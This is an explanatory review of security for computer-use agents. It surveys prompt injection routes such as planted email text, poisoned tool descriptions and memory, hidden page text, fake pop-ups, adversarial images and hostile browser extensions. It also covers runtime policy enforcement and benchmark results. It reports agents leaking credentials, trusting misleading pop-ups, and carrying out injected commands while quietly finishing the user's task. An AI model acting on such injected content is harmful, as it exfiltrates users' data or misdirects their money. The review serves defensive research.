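# Security architectures for computer-use agents: input-side defences and runtime policy enforcement

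## How a computer-use agent works and where defences can sit

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a computer on someone's behalf. People use such agents to fill in forms, sort mail, edit documents and pay bills. The agent works in a loop. The model receives a screenshot, the structure of a web page or the contents of a file, and responds with a click, keystrokes, a command or a function call. It then receives the result and chooses its next action.

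That reach also makes computer-use agents worth attacking. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads during its task, such as an email or a web page, and has some chance of changing what the agent does next. Input-side defences act on the untrusted content, or on how the model treats it, before the model chooses an action. Runtime policy enforcement checks each proposed action against rules before it takes effect, regardless of why the model proposed it. How much either can achieve depends on where it sits in the agent's loop and what information is available to it there.

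### One turn of the loop

When a user asks an agent to pay an invoice that arrived by email, the request reaches the model through the agent runtime, ordinary software that builds the model's input, carries out the model's actions and returns the results. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for letting Claude models operate a desktop, describes this exchange step by step.

The runtime first assembles an input from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far. Anthropic's current toolset has 17 tools, among them `screenshot`, `left_click`, `type` and `scroll`. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run one tool with particular arguments, such as a left click at position (512, 742). Nothing happens on the computer until the runtime reads the request and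 performs the click inside a container or virtual machine. The runtime then captures the outcome, adds it to the record and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool, or when it reaches a limit the developer has set. Paying the invoice might take a dozen turns, from opening the mail program to pressing the bank's confirm button.

The model never controls the computer directly. Ordinary code carries out the actions it proposes, so a defender can use that code to block an action before it takes effect. Claude often returns several actions in one reply (click, type, take a screenshot), and the runtime performs them in order. A whole payment could therefore go through in a single turn, so Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to ask before each action rather than once per reply.

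The details of the loop vary between systems. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop with six steps. Two of them, fetching documents from a database and reasoning before the tool call, are optional. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes the openJiuwen agent, which lets developers attach extra code before each model call and before and after each tool call. These hooks help steer the agent through long tasks, but they are also natural places for a security check.

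### Typed calls and bare clicks

How much such a check can determine depends heavily on the kind of action. A program that intercepts a typed call such as `send_email(to, subject, body)` can read the recipient and compare it with a list of approved addresses. But a call such as `click(512, 742)` contains only coordinates, so the program would need to know what was on the screen at that moment to tell whether the click lands on Send, Cancel or an empty patch of desktop. Keystrokes are hardly more informative. Anthropic's `type` tool enters text wherever the keyboard focus is, so a checker cannot tell from the call alone whether a string of digits is an account number or a search term.

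A click carries little meaning by itself, but it can have serious consequences. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a click can confirm a destructive operation, and that the screen can change in the short delay between the agent looking and clicking. They also observe that replacing clicks with shell commands or other high-level calls often makes actions easier to audit but gives each action more authority.

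Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, while rules at too high a level may have nothing concrete to enforce. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) encountered the same problem in *The Devil is in the Context* when they classified the attacks in nine benchmarks, partly by whether an attack changes the agent's actions or only the contents of those actions. They had to enter "unknown" for two benchmarks built around graphical interfaces, because generic interface actions carry no label for what they do. Before a rule can apply to a click, something has to translate the coordinates into a function of the application. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) attempts this by analysing the application's code.

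### One input, several levels of trust

The record that the runtime sends to the model mixes text from different sources, which Wang and colleagues sort by trust. They treat the system prompt and the user's request as trusted, and whatever tools return as untrusted, since outsiders may have written it. Retrieval databases and training data fall in between because most researchers treat them as safe, but some attacks start there. In the invoice task, the developer wrote the system prompt, the user wrote the request, and anyone could have written the email. The model receives all of it as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

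Developers put labels around each part of the model's input to separate it from the rest, and model makers train their models to rank the parts by source. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for model behaviour, describes a "chain of command" that assigns an authority level to every instruction. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists that version's levels from highest to lowest as platform, developer, user, guideline and untrusted text. But the model has to apply this ranking itself, and nothing outside the model enforces it.

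Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries fixed SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database engine separately, so the engine never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns against expecting the same fix for prompt injection, because a language model has no separate channel for data and predicts the next token from all the text so far. David C grants that marking untrusted text makes injection harder, but the model still has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found support for this in models' internal activity, where the source a model assigns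 to a passage depends more on how the passage sounds than on the tag around it. Delimiters can therefore influence how a model treats text but can't guarantee it. Anthropic trains Claude to resist injection, but still warns developers that the model sometimes follows commands it finds in content even when they conflict with the user's instructions.

A lot of an agent's legitimate work consists of following instructions that don't come from the user, so a defence can't simply have it ignore them all. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that asks the reader to send a completed report to a certain address. That sentence is material to summarise if the user wanted a summary, but a valid command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the manual for a new tool is also outside text, and its whole purpose is to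 change the agent's behaviour. They compare the situation to a web browser, which loads scripts written by strangers but confines what each script can reach. In the invoice task, the user wants the agent to take the amount and the due date from the email, so a defence that blocks the email entirely would prevent the payment as well as the attack.

### The invoice, attacked in two ways

In case A, the email contains the invoice and an instruction to send files from the user's computer to a stranger. In case B, the email is an ordinary-looking invoice with no instruction, but the account number belongs to the attacker.

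Programmers separate control flow (which steps run, and in what order) from data flow (which values go into each step). Case A changes the control flow, because the agent takes an action nobody asked for. Case B leaves the control flow as the user would expect. The agent reads the email, fills in the payment and confirms it, but the money goes to a thief. Attacks like case B, which change only a value inside an expected action, are called argument tampering.

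The distinction matters because a guarantee about one flow does not cover the other. For agents, control-flow integrity means that untrusted content cannot add, remove or reorder the actions in the agent's plan. A system with that property would stop case A but not case B, where the attack adds no action. Chang and colleagues give their own payment example, in which a check on tool names and their order passes an expected payment call that sends money to an unauthorised account. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, likewise list injected instructions and injected data as separate routes of attack, and give attacker-supplied payment details as an example of injected data.

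*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to judge whether case B is an attack on the agent or plain invoice fraud, which fools human clerks too. It defines planted content as an injection when the content tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine, whether or not it reads like an instruction. If the source does have that authority, a false statement is misinformation, and catching it ordinarily takes independent evidence. In the paper's example, a buyer's complaint claims a refund of $1,074.99, the platform's order record authorises $899.99, and the user has said that the order record settles the amount. The complaint is therefore an injection, because the buyer has no authority to set the refund.

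For the invoice, the result of this test depends on information outside the email. Suppose the user's company keeps a record of its suppliers' bank details, and this record determines where payments go. The email then has no authority over the account number, and a defence can check the number against the record if it has access to it and is designed to treat it as authoritative. Without such a record, the email is the only source for the number. Inspecting the agent's behaviour would not reveal that the payment is wrong, so somebody would have to ring the supplier to check.

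### Ideas from older systems

Computer security has dealt with untrustworthy components for decades, and most designs for agents borrow from that work. Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that can read one mailbox and make one payment, but cannot upload files, could not carry out the instruction in case A even if the email had completely deceived it. But an agent's task changes with every request. An agent whose user wants a comment on one issue in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions should change, but by then, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out, untrusted text from the page is already in the model's input.

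A small error in an agent's permissions can be enough to expose secrets. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but mistakenly allowed one common network command to run without it. An attacker could inject instructions that made the agent use that command to leak secrets from the developer's machine.

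A reference monitor checks every relevant action, is small enough for people to verify, and is protected so that the software it checks cannot alter it. The US standards body NIST includes these three requirements in its catalogue of security controls (CSF Tools, *AC-25*). In agent designs, the part that makes the decision is often called a policy engine. It takes a proposed action and its context and returns allow, deny or ask.

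The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. Designers try to keep it small. An agent's trusted computing base includes the model if safety depends on the model declining to follow injected instructions, which Christodorescu and colleagues regard as a poor foundation. An attacker can search for the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate checker gets wrong, and nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program, and puts enforcement outside it. However, even a perfectly enforced policy may not capture what the user meant. If the policy permits payments to any account, a flawless monitor will still allow case B.

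### Six places on the loop

A defence can attach to the loop at six points. The table lists them roughly in the order they come up in the invoice task, except that a plan has to exist before the agent opens the email.

| Position | When it acts | What a defence can do there |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Before the email or screenshot enters the model's input | Remove, flag or mark suspicious text |
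| Model | While the model processes the input | Give less weight to instructions from low-authority sources, through training |
| Plan | Before the agent reads the email | Fix the permitted actions from the user's request alone |
| Proposed action | After the model replies, before the runtime acts | Compare the call with rules, then allow, deny or ask |
| Operating system or browser | When the action reaches a file, the network or a website | Refuse access, whatever the runtime has allowed |
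| Isolated component | When a sensitive operation needs approval | Hold rules or keys where the agent and its runtime cannot change them |

Products combine several of these defences. Anthropic trains the model, runs classifiers over returned screenshots to flag likely injections, and recommends keeping the agent away from sensitive data. Research is spread less evenly. Wang and colleagues collected 41 defence papers up to October 2025. Of these, 18 work on the text going into or out of the model, 7 on the model itself, and 16 at what Wang and colleagues call the execution level, which includes planning, checks on tool calls and isolation.

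Early defences can examine the text of the email, which contains most of the evidence of what an attacker is trying to do, but they rely on a classifier or a model that can misjudge it. Later checks can be simple and strict, but they have less information about what an action means. For example, when the agent pays the invoice through the bank's website, a check in the operating system observes an encrypted connection to the bank, which looks the same whichever account number it carries.

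A defence's distance from the agent also affects what an attacker can break. A policy engine inside the runtime has access to a good deal of information about the task, but if the agent can run commands and edit files with the same permissions as the runtime, a hijacked agent may be able to rewrite the engine's rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as a potential attacker of the trusted computing base and calls for every interface the model can reach to withstand hostile use. Moving the check into an isolated component puts the rules out of the agent's reach. But the component still needs information about the agent's actions, and if that comes only from the runtime, a compromised runtime can misreport the payment.

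## Kinds of attack on computer-use and tool-using agents

Both invoice attacks reach the agent by email. Attackers have other routes, and a defence that covers only one route will miss attacks that use the others. To identify which defences could stop an attack, it helps to know where the attacker's content enters, what carries it, what it changes in the agent's behaviour and what harm follows. The table classifies the two invoice attacks on these four axes.

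| Axis | Possible values | Case A: stolen files | Case B: changed account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | User's prompt; content read during the task; tool descriptions and add-ons; stored memory; other agents | Content read during the task | Content read during the task |
| Carrier | Visible text; hidden text; pop-ups and fake interface elements; altered images | Visible or hidden text | Visible text |
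| What changes | A new action; a tampered argument; a wrong choice between legitimate steps; the runtime itself | A new action | A tampered argument |
| Harm | Loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Confidentiality | Integrity |

The harms in the bottom row are the traditional ones in computer security. A breach of confidentiality exposes data to people who shouldn't have it. A breach of integrity changes data or actions without authorization, and a breach of availability stops a system from working.

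### Entry points

The user's prompt can carry an attack if the user pastes in text that somebody else wrote. Researchers call this direct prompt injection. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected, 17 deal with direct injection and 20 with indirect injection, which now accounts for most of the research specific to agents.

Tool descriptions are easier to overlook. They are in the model's input from the start, so whoever writes one can give the model instructions before the agent opens any page. Kim and colleagues call this tool poisoning, a term they also use for tools that contain malicious code. A filter that scans only tool outputs would not catch a poisoned description.

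Many agents also keep notes or past chats between sessions. Kim and colleagues attribute memory poisoning to an internal adversary, who already has access to the agent's components, and they consider such attackers powerful but less practical. More recent evidence suggests that outsiders can poison an agent's memory too. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports that three agentic browsers (browsers with a built-in agent) mixed content from previously visited sites into later answers. A phishing page could therefore leave a false telephone number for the user's bank in the chat history, without containing any instruction, and the agent might offer that number long afterwards, when it can no longer tell where the number came from. According to a summary by the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, a July 2026 preprint by Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues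 found that text planted in an agent's memory files could be used to attack current and future sessions, though the effect differed between systems, models and objectives.

When several agents share a job, the output of one becomes the input of another, so an agent that never goes online can receive an instruction from a web page through another agent that has read the page. Two papers in Wang and colleagues' collection describe attacks that hijack such systems, one through the messages the agents pass and the other through the state they agree on.

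### Carriers

Wang and colleagues class the attack text as invisible in 27 of the 37 papers and visible in 10. They use "invisible" broadly, to include 11 papers in which an algorithm tunes a string of characters that a person can see but would not recognise as an instruction. Another 10 papers bury the text in long documents or logs, 3 encode it, and 3 hide it in images or page layouts.

Hidden text works as an attack only if the agent reads it, and products differ in whether they do. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome read page elements that the browser never displays, while the agents in Chrome, Edge, Brave, Firefox and Comet did not. Every agent they tested read text outside the part of the page shown on the user's screen, so a user watching the screen may not see everything the agent reads.

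Attackers may not need to hide their text. In *MIRAGE*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed attack text in the parts of phone screens where strangers normally write, such as product reviews and comments. They tested five models on 1,111 altered screenshots from ten popular apps, and counted an attack as successful if the model's next action was the one the attacker wanted. Success rates ranged from 23.0% to 30.2%. How realistic the text looked barely correlated with success (−0.03), so filtering out unrealistic text would be of little use. The attacker's goal mattered most, followed by the app, with success rates averaging 43% on Amazon screens and 20% on TikTok screens. These figures come from single decisions on still images by fairly small models, such as GPT-4o mini, so they don't measure how often a current agent would carry out a whole attack.

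Pop-ups and fake interface elements exploit agents' habit of clicking on things to get on with their task. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) includes 50 tasks in which a misleading pop-up appears, and reports whether the agent clicked the option that expressed trust in the pop-up. Over three attempts per task, Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so at least once in 94% of tasks, Claude 4.5 Opus in 44%, and the open models in 92% to 100%.

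An attacker can also alter an image, without adding words, so that the model misreads it as a reason to act. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested such images on five open models in 600 cases, with one attempt per case. The model produced the text the attacker wanted in 84.5% of cases, the runtime accepted that text as an action in 47.0%, and the attack changed something on the machine in 20.3%. Reporting only the first figure would have made the attack look about four times as effective as it was.

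Even the 20.3% depended on favourable conditions. Each image was tuned against the same model it was used to attack, which requires access to that model's internals, so the result is weak evidence about closed models. Every legitimate task also already called for opening a terminal, where the attacker's command had to run.

### What the attack changes

Case A adds an action to the agent's plan, and the user may not notice. In some of Liu and colleagues' successful attacks, the agent ran the attacker's command and then finished its original task.

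Case B changes an argument, and the two surveys treat it differently. It fits Kim and colleagues' category of injected data, which also covers malicious software packages that an agent picks up during an ordinary task. Wang and colleagues define indirect injection as adversarial instructions in outside resources, so an invoice that contains no instruction does not clearly fit their scheme.

An attacker can also choose which authorised action the agent takes, without changing the actions or their arguments. Researchers call this branch steering. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice if the goods have arrived and to hold it otherwise. A forged delivery note makes the agent pay. The user authorised both steps, and the account number is correct.

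Finally, an attacker can target the runtime instead of the model. If another program can forge the user's click or answer an approval prompt, the model receives what looks like a genuine request from the user. It can then behave as its makers intended and still do what the attacker wants. This kind of attack does not fit neatly into either survey's categories. Kim and colleagues' internal adversary comes closest, but the two routes they list for it are poisoning the model and its memory.

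### How the surveys count harm

Of the 37 attack papers, Wang and colleagues assign 30 to integrity, 4 to confidentiality and 2 to availability (these add up to 36, not 37). Both availability papers attack the model's reasoning step. Availability attacks are therefore little studied, although Kim and colleagues describe several kinds, such as driving an agent into endless loops or making it run up charges for outside services.

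The low number for confidentiality is misleading. To steal data through an agent, an attacker usually has to make it do something unauthorised, so the same attack can be counted as data theft or as an unauthorised action. Nearly all of the 2026 demonstrations on shipped browsers end in stolen data, and Wang and colleagues themselves observe that data theft and hijacking increasingly go together.

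Kim and colleagues avoid some of this trouble by separating causes from consequences. They reviewed 128 papers, including 51 on attack methods and 60 on defences. They sort attackers by access: outsiders who can only plant content, attackers who can write to the agent's input, and insiders who can reach its components. They list six routes of attack and seven risks. Four of the risks are weaknesses, such as following the wrong instruction or letting data flow anywhere, and the other three correspond to confidentiality, integrity and availability. A single incident can involve several of these risks. In their account of EchoLeak, a malicious document in a company email entered through an untrusted channel, exploited the free flow of data inside the agent, and sent private information to the attacker's server without any action by the user.

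Wang and colleagues focus more on how attackers produce their text. People wrote it by hand or used rules of thumb in 23 of the 37 papers, and algorithms searched for it in 14. Defences and benchmarks mostly rely on hand-written text, which Wang and colleagues think creates a false sense of security. The attacks in 28 of the 37 papers need no access to the model's internals, which is bad news for defenders.

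Adding the two surveys' totals would be misleading because the surveys had different inclusion criteria. Wang and colleagues included attacks on plain language models and on applications such as translators, because an attacker could adapt them to agents. Kim and colleagues excluded work on standalone models and drew on industry reports as well as research papers. Both searches ended in October 2025. The totals count papers, so they reflect what researchers chose to study, which may differ a good deal from what attackers do.

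### Harm without an attacker

An agent can cause harm without an injection. Ding and colleagues built 300 desktop tasks that each start with an innocent request. In 159 of them, the danger comes from the environment, such as a phishing site or a pop-up. The other 141 come closest to having no attacker, because the task looks routine but carrying it out causes the harm. For example, a user asks the agent to forward a document to someone outside the company, and the document contains confidential credentials.

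Ding and colleagues tested models on 141 tasks and counted a task as harmful if any of three runs caused harm. The share of harmful tasks averaged 40.4% for Claude 4.5 Opus, 62.4% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and more than 90% for the open models. Both Claude models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

The models refused far more often when the requests were reworded to be openly malicious. They mostly refused in the first few steps and rarely later, when the harm became apparent. Splitting up the work made things worse. Across all 300 tasks, Sonnet's rate rose from 73.0% when it worked alone to 92.7% when a GPT-5 model divided each task and Sonnet carried out the pieces. Each piece can look harmless to a model that doesn't see the whole task.

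A task like the forwarded-document example contains no injection for a filter to detect. A rule that stops credentials from leaving the company would apply whether or not an attacker was involved.

Kim and colleagues describe an attack that exploits a mistake by the model. Language models sometimes invent names of software packages, and they tend to repeat the same ones. Attackers register malicious packages under those names and wait for an agent to install one.

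### Agentic browsers and the same-origin policy

Browsers introduced the same-origin policy in 1995. It stops one site's pages from reading or changing another's, so people can safely keep their bank open next to a site they don't trust. But an agent that reads several sites for the user can carry information between them.

Many web pages contain frames, which display content from elsewhere, such as an advertisement. In January and February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers and found that some of the agents could read across the boundary between a page and its frames.

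| Browser agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into pages when the user asks | Reads masked passwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, if logged in |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | With permission | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
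| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

In Atlas's Agent Mode, the researchers got a page to steal content from another site's frame inside it. They also got a frame to steal from the page around it, which is more worrying because a malicious advertisement could steal a user's email this way. Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet met the preconditions for this attack, but the researchers didn't find a working injection for them and had not tried to develop sophisticated ones. In their basic test, the user told the agent to do whatever the page said, which is much easier for the attacker than a real injection. Atlas complied and the other three refused.

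Ordinary browser code used to enforce the separation between sites, but in these four browsers that separation is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner were most concerned about Claude for Chrome, which can run its own code inside any page and so could do more damage if an injection succeeded.

The safer products were also less useful. Firefox's agent receives a page's text only when the user presses a button to summarise it, and it can't act on the page.

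The researchers notified the vendors more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers called thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, later said that Perplexity had also declined it and that Anthropic and Firefox had not responded. Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study.

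Other testers found similar weaknesses. *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) reports 30 privacy vulnerabilities across eight browser agents, with at least one in each. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes working exploits that stole data or confused one logged-in session with another, and recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. It names no products because the affected vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

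### Attacks through ordinary content

LayerX, a browser security firm, tried one malicious web page on five agentic browsers and on Anthropic's Chrome extension. All six agents copied login credentials from a code repository where the user was logged in and gave them to the attacker. The credentials were harmless test data. LayerX does not say how many attempts it made, so the attack's success rate is unknown.

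According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, but Anthropic's patch failed. Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never answered. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), which covered the tests in June, did not include the vendors' own accounts.

At Black Hat USA 2026, Zenity Labs turned five browser agents against their users using an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, the victims did not have to click anything. The five included Copilot in Edge, which was one of the more restricted agents in Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, so last winter's ranking may not stay reliable for long.

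### Extensions that pose as the user

A malicious browser extension normally has only the permissions the user granted it. If it can give instructions to an agent, it also gains the agent's access to mail, files and logged-in accounts. The user has to install the extension first, but several researchers showed in 2026 that the attack required little else.

In April, LayerX reported that any other extension, even one without special permissions, could send commands to Claude's Chrome extension, which did not check who sent them. According to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude's Chrome extension*, LayerX used the flaw to share private Google Drive files, read and send email, and take source code from a private repository. It also removed on-screen labels marking sensitive information, so that the agent's actions looked legitimate to the agent itself.

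Anthropic replied within a day that it already knew of the problem. On 6 May it released a fix that requires approval for privileged actions. LayerX called the fix partial because its researcher could still take over the agent in some situations by switching it to a more privileged mode without the user's consent. Anthropic did not answer CyberScoop's request for comment.

In July, Manifold Security found another way to attack the same product. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude for Chrome runs certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but did not check that a person had made the click. Another extension could therefore fake a click and have the agent read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had allowed Claude to act without asking, because the agent would then read the data silently.

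The problem also affects other vendors' agents. In September, Gal Weizman of Forever Security disclosed BragJack, a demonstration in which one extension took control of the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) lists effects ranging from reading local files and browsing history to using the camera and microphone, though *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (The Hacker News, 2026) notes that only some of the demonstrations went that far. Google and Microsoft issued patches, and other vendors paid Weizman bounties.

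The most recent finding affects designs that ask a human before a risky action. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (November 2026) describes extensions that could abuse a Claude feature called Dispatch to approve prompts and run code through the Claude Desktop application. Even when a policy engine is right to ask for permission, the prompt offers no protection if the attacker's software can approve it.

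## How attacks and defences are measured

The browser demonstrations show that attackers can take over shipped agents, but they give little idea of how often an attempt works. To measure that, researchers need a set of tasks, a set of attacks and a rule for deciding whether the attacker won. Each of these choices can change the result a great deal, so readers need to know all three to interpret a reported percentage.

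### Four rates

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents that call tools, defined three of the four rates used here. The attack success rate is the share of attack trials in which the attacker reaches their goal. In the invoice example, this means that the user's files reach the stranger (case A) or the money goes to the wrong account (case B). Utility without attack is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes. Utility under attack is the share of attack trials in which the agent still completes the user's task and does nothing harmful on the attacker's behalf.

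A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags as attacks. *WAInjectBench* (2025), which compares injection detectors for web agents, therefore tests them on harmless samples as well as malicious ones. Even a low rate can cause problems because agents read so much. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages and its mistakes are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of tasks that involve 50 harmless pages.

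Correct alarms can also stop an agent from completing users' tasks. *Conartist* (Rong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a forum site, with an extra check that scanned each new screenshot and returned a refusal if it found suspicious content. The agent completed 41.7% of users' tasks overall, and none when the attack text was blatant. An attacker who can't hijack such an agent can still stop it from working, which would show up in utility under attack but not in the attack success rate.

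### Low scores for the wrong reason

An attack success rate can be low because the agent is too incapable to carry out the attack, which Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) call "security through incompetence" in *WASP*. They tested an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI had trained to give web content less authority than the user. The attacks diverted this agent from its task in 53.6% of 84 cases, but the attacker never reached the final goal. The agent also completed only 29.8% of the users' tasks. An agent based on the more capable o1 model completed 70.2% of the users' tasks, and the attacker reached the goal in 16.7% of cases.

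In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) report both a success rate and an attempt rate, which is the share of cases in which the agent starts to pursue the attacker's goal, whether or not it achieves it. They run each case three times and count an attack as successful if any run succeeds. When the attacker used a forum post to try to steal files, an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the theft in 71.7% of cases but never completed it.

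More capable models lost this accidental protection. Liao and colleagues took 50 of the most successful attacks and made each agent find its own way to the page containing the attack. The attacks succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 50% of cases and against the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 in 83% (38 of 46). Both rates are higher than a random sample of attacks would give, but the increase between the two models is still large.

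The attack success rate then fell back to 50% with Opus 4.6, the same as with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the attacks failed for different reasons. Of the 25 attacks that failed against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15 failed because the agent never reached the right page. Opus 4.6 recognised all 25 of the attacks that failed against it.

### From typed calls to whole desktops

The 2024 benchmarks tested agents that act through typed tool calls. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case starts after the agent has fetched the attacker's text, and often ends with the agent's next action. If the attack needs a second step, GPT-4 generates the result of the first. The main results exclude invalid outputs, which could otherwise make a model look safer than it is.

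AgentDojo tests agents on whole tasks. Its first version simulated office, team chat, travel and banking services, and combined 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 cases. In one banking case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker tries to make it send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Ordinary code then checks whether the transfer took place. This example is closer to case A than to case B, because the attacker adds a payment instead of altering the one the user requested.

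*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) tests several types of attack and defences against them. But its attacker often has access to the user's information and prompts, which Evtimov and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Later benchmarks moved to the web and the desktop. WASP runs copies of GitLab and Reddit where the attacker, like any other user, can post issues and comments but can't redesign pages or create pop-ups. RedTeamCUA connects copies of three web platforms to a full Linux desktop, so a forum post can lead to damage on the user's machine. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) places visible attack text in replicas of five services, including Amazon and Messenger. OS-Harm also uses a virtual desktop, though Liao and colleagues note that it doesn't isolate the browser.

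| Benchmark | Environment | Attack cases | Attacker's goal | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Simulated tool responses | 1,054 | Direct harm or data theft | The agent's next tool calls |
| AgentDojo | Simulated office, chat, travel and banking services | 629 at first | Unwanted actions, such as a transfer or a leaked security code | Code that inspects the final state |
| WASP | Copies of GitLab and Reddit | 84 | Account access, deletion, data theft, harassment | Code for the final goal; a language model for diversion |
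| VPI-Bench | Replicas of five online services, often with access to the user's computer | 306 | Unauthorised actions, data theft or both | Majority vote of three language models |
| RedTeamCUA | Linux desktop with copies of three web platforms | 864 | Stealing files, damaging data or disabling services | Code for success; a language model for attempts |

Some scoring methods can themselves be attacked. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided language-model judges because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Liao and colleagues make the same criticism of OS-Harm, which relies on such a judge. Cao and colleagues had three models vote on each outcome. Compared with human labels, the vote was 98% accurate on whether the agent attempted the attack and 95% on whether it succeeded. That accuracy is enough for the high success rates they measured, but a 5% error rate is too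 high to reliably measure a true success rate of 1% or 2%.

Comparisons within a benchmark can mislead as well. On the Amazon replica, Cao and colleagues found that attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 31.7% of the time in Anthropic's own computer-use setup and 100% in an open-source browser framework. They credit Anthropic's defences for the lower rates in its setup. However, the two setups ran different test cases, and on Messenger attacks succeeded more often in Anthropic's setup (46.2%) than in the browser framework (16.7%). The user's request also made a large difference. In the email cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 96.7% of the attacks when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary.

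### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

In a static test, every agent faces the same prepared attack text. This makes results easy to compare, but a developer can score well by blocking that text. The choice of text can also favour one model over another. When Zhan and colleagues made their attacker's instructions more forceful, the attack success rate against GPT-4 rose from 23.6% to 47.0%, while the rate against Claude 2 fell from 11.4% to 3.4%.

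An attacker who knows the defence would choose whichever version of an attack works against it. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore argued for testing defences with adaptive attacks, and designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add them. They sometimes approximate such an attacker by trying several attacks on each case and counting the case as a success for the attacker if any of them works.

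Rong and colleagues used an attacking program that revises its approach based on how the agent responds. Their test set has 80 user tasks in 11 areas, such as email, databases and travel, and 576 attack instances with 30 different goals. The agent runs in a sandbox in OpenClaw, an open-source agent runtime. After each run, code checks what changed in the environment and what reached the attacker's simulated servers, so an attack doesn't count as successful if the agent merely agrees to help. The results below allow up to three attempts per instance.

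| Model | One direct instruction | Fixed multi-step attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 0% | 3.0% | 32.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 5.6% | 22.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 5.2% | 21.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 2.1% | 17.2% |

A static test with one planted instruction per case would have given all four models a perfect score. The agents completed between 87% and 92% of the users' tasks during the adaptive attacks, so many users would have had no obvious reason to suspect an attack.

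These rates assume an attacker who can rehearse against the same task and read a record of what the agent did. Rong and colleagues also reused the strategies from rehearsal without that feedback. The strategies succeeded 3.65% of the time when the researchers had changed the user's goal and 2.78% of the time when they had assigned tasks at random. The figures in the table show how far a well-prepared attacker could get. Most outsiders don't know what the user has asked for, so the risk to an ordinary user is probably lower.

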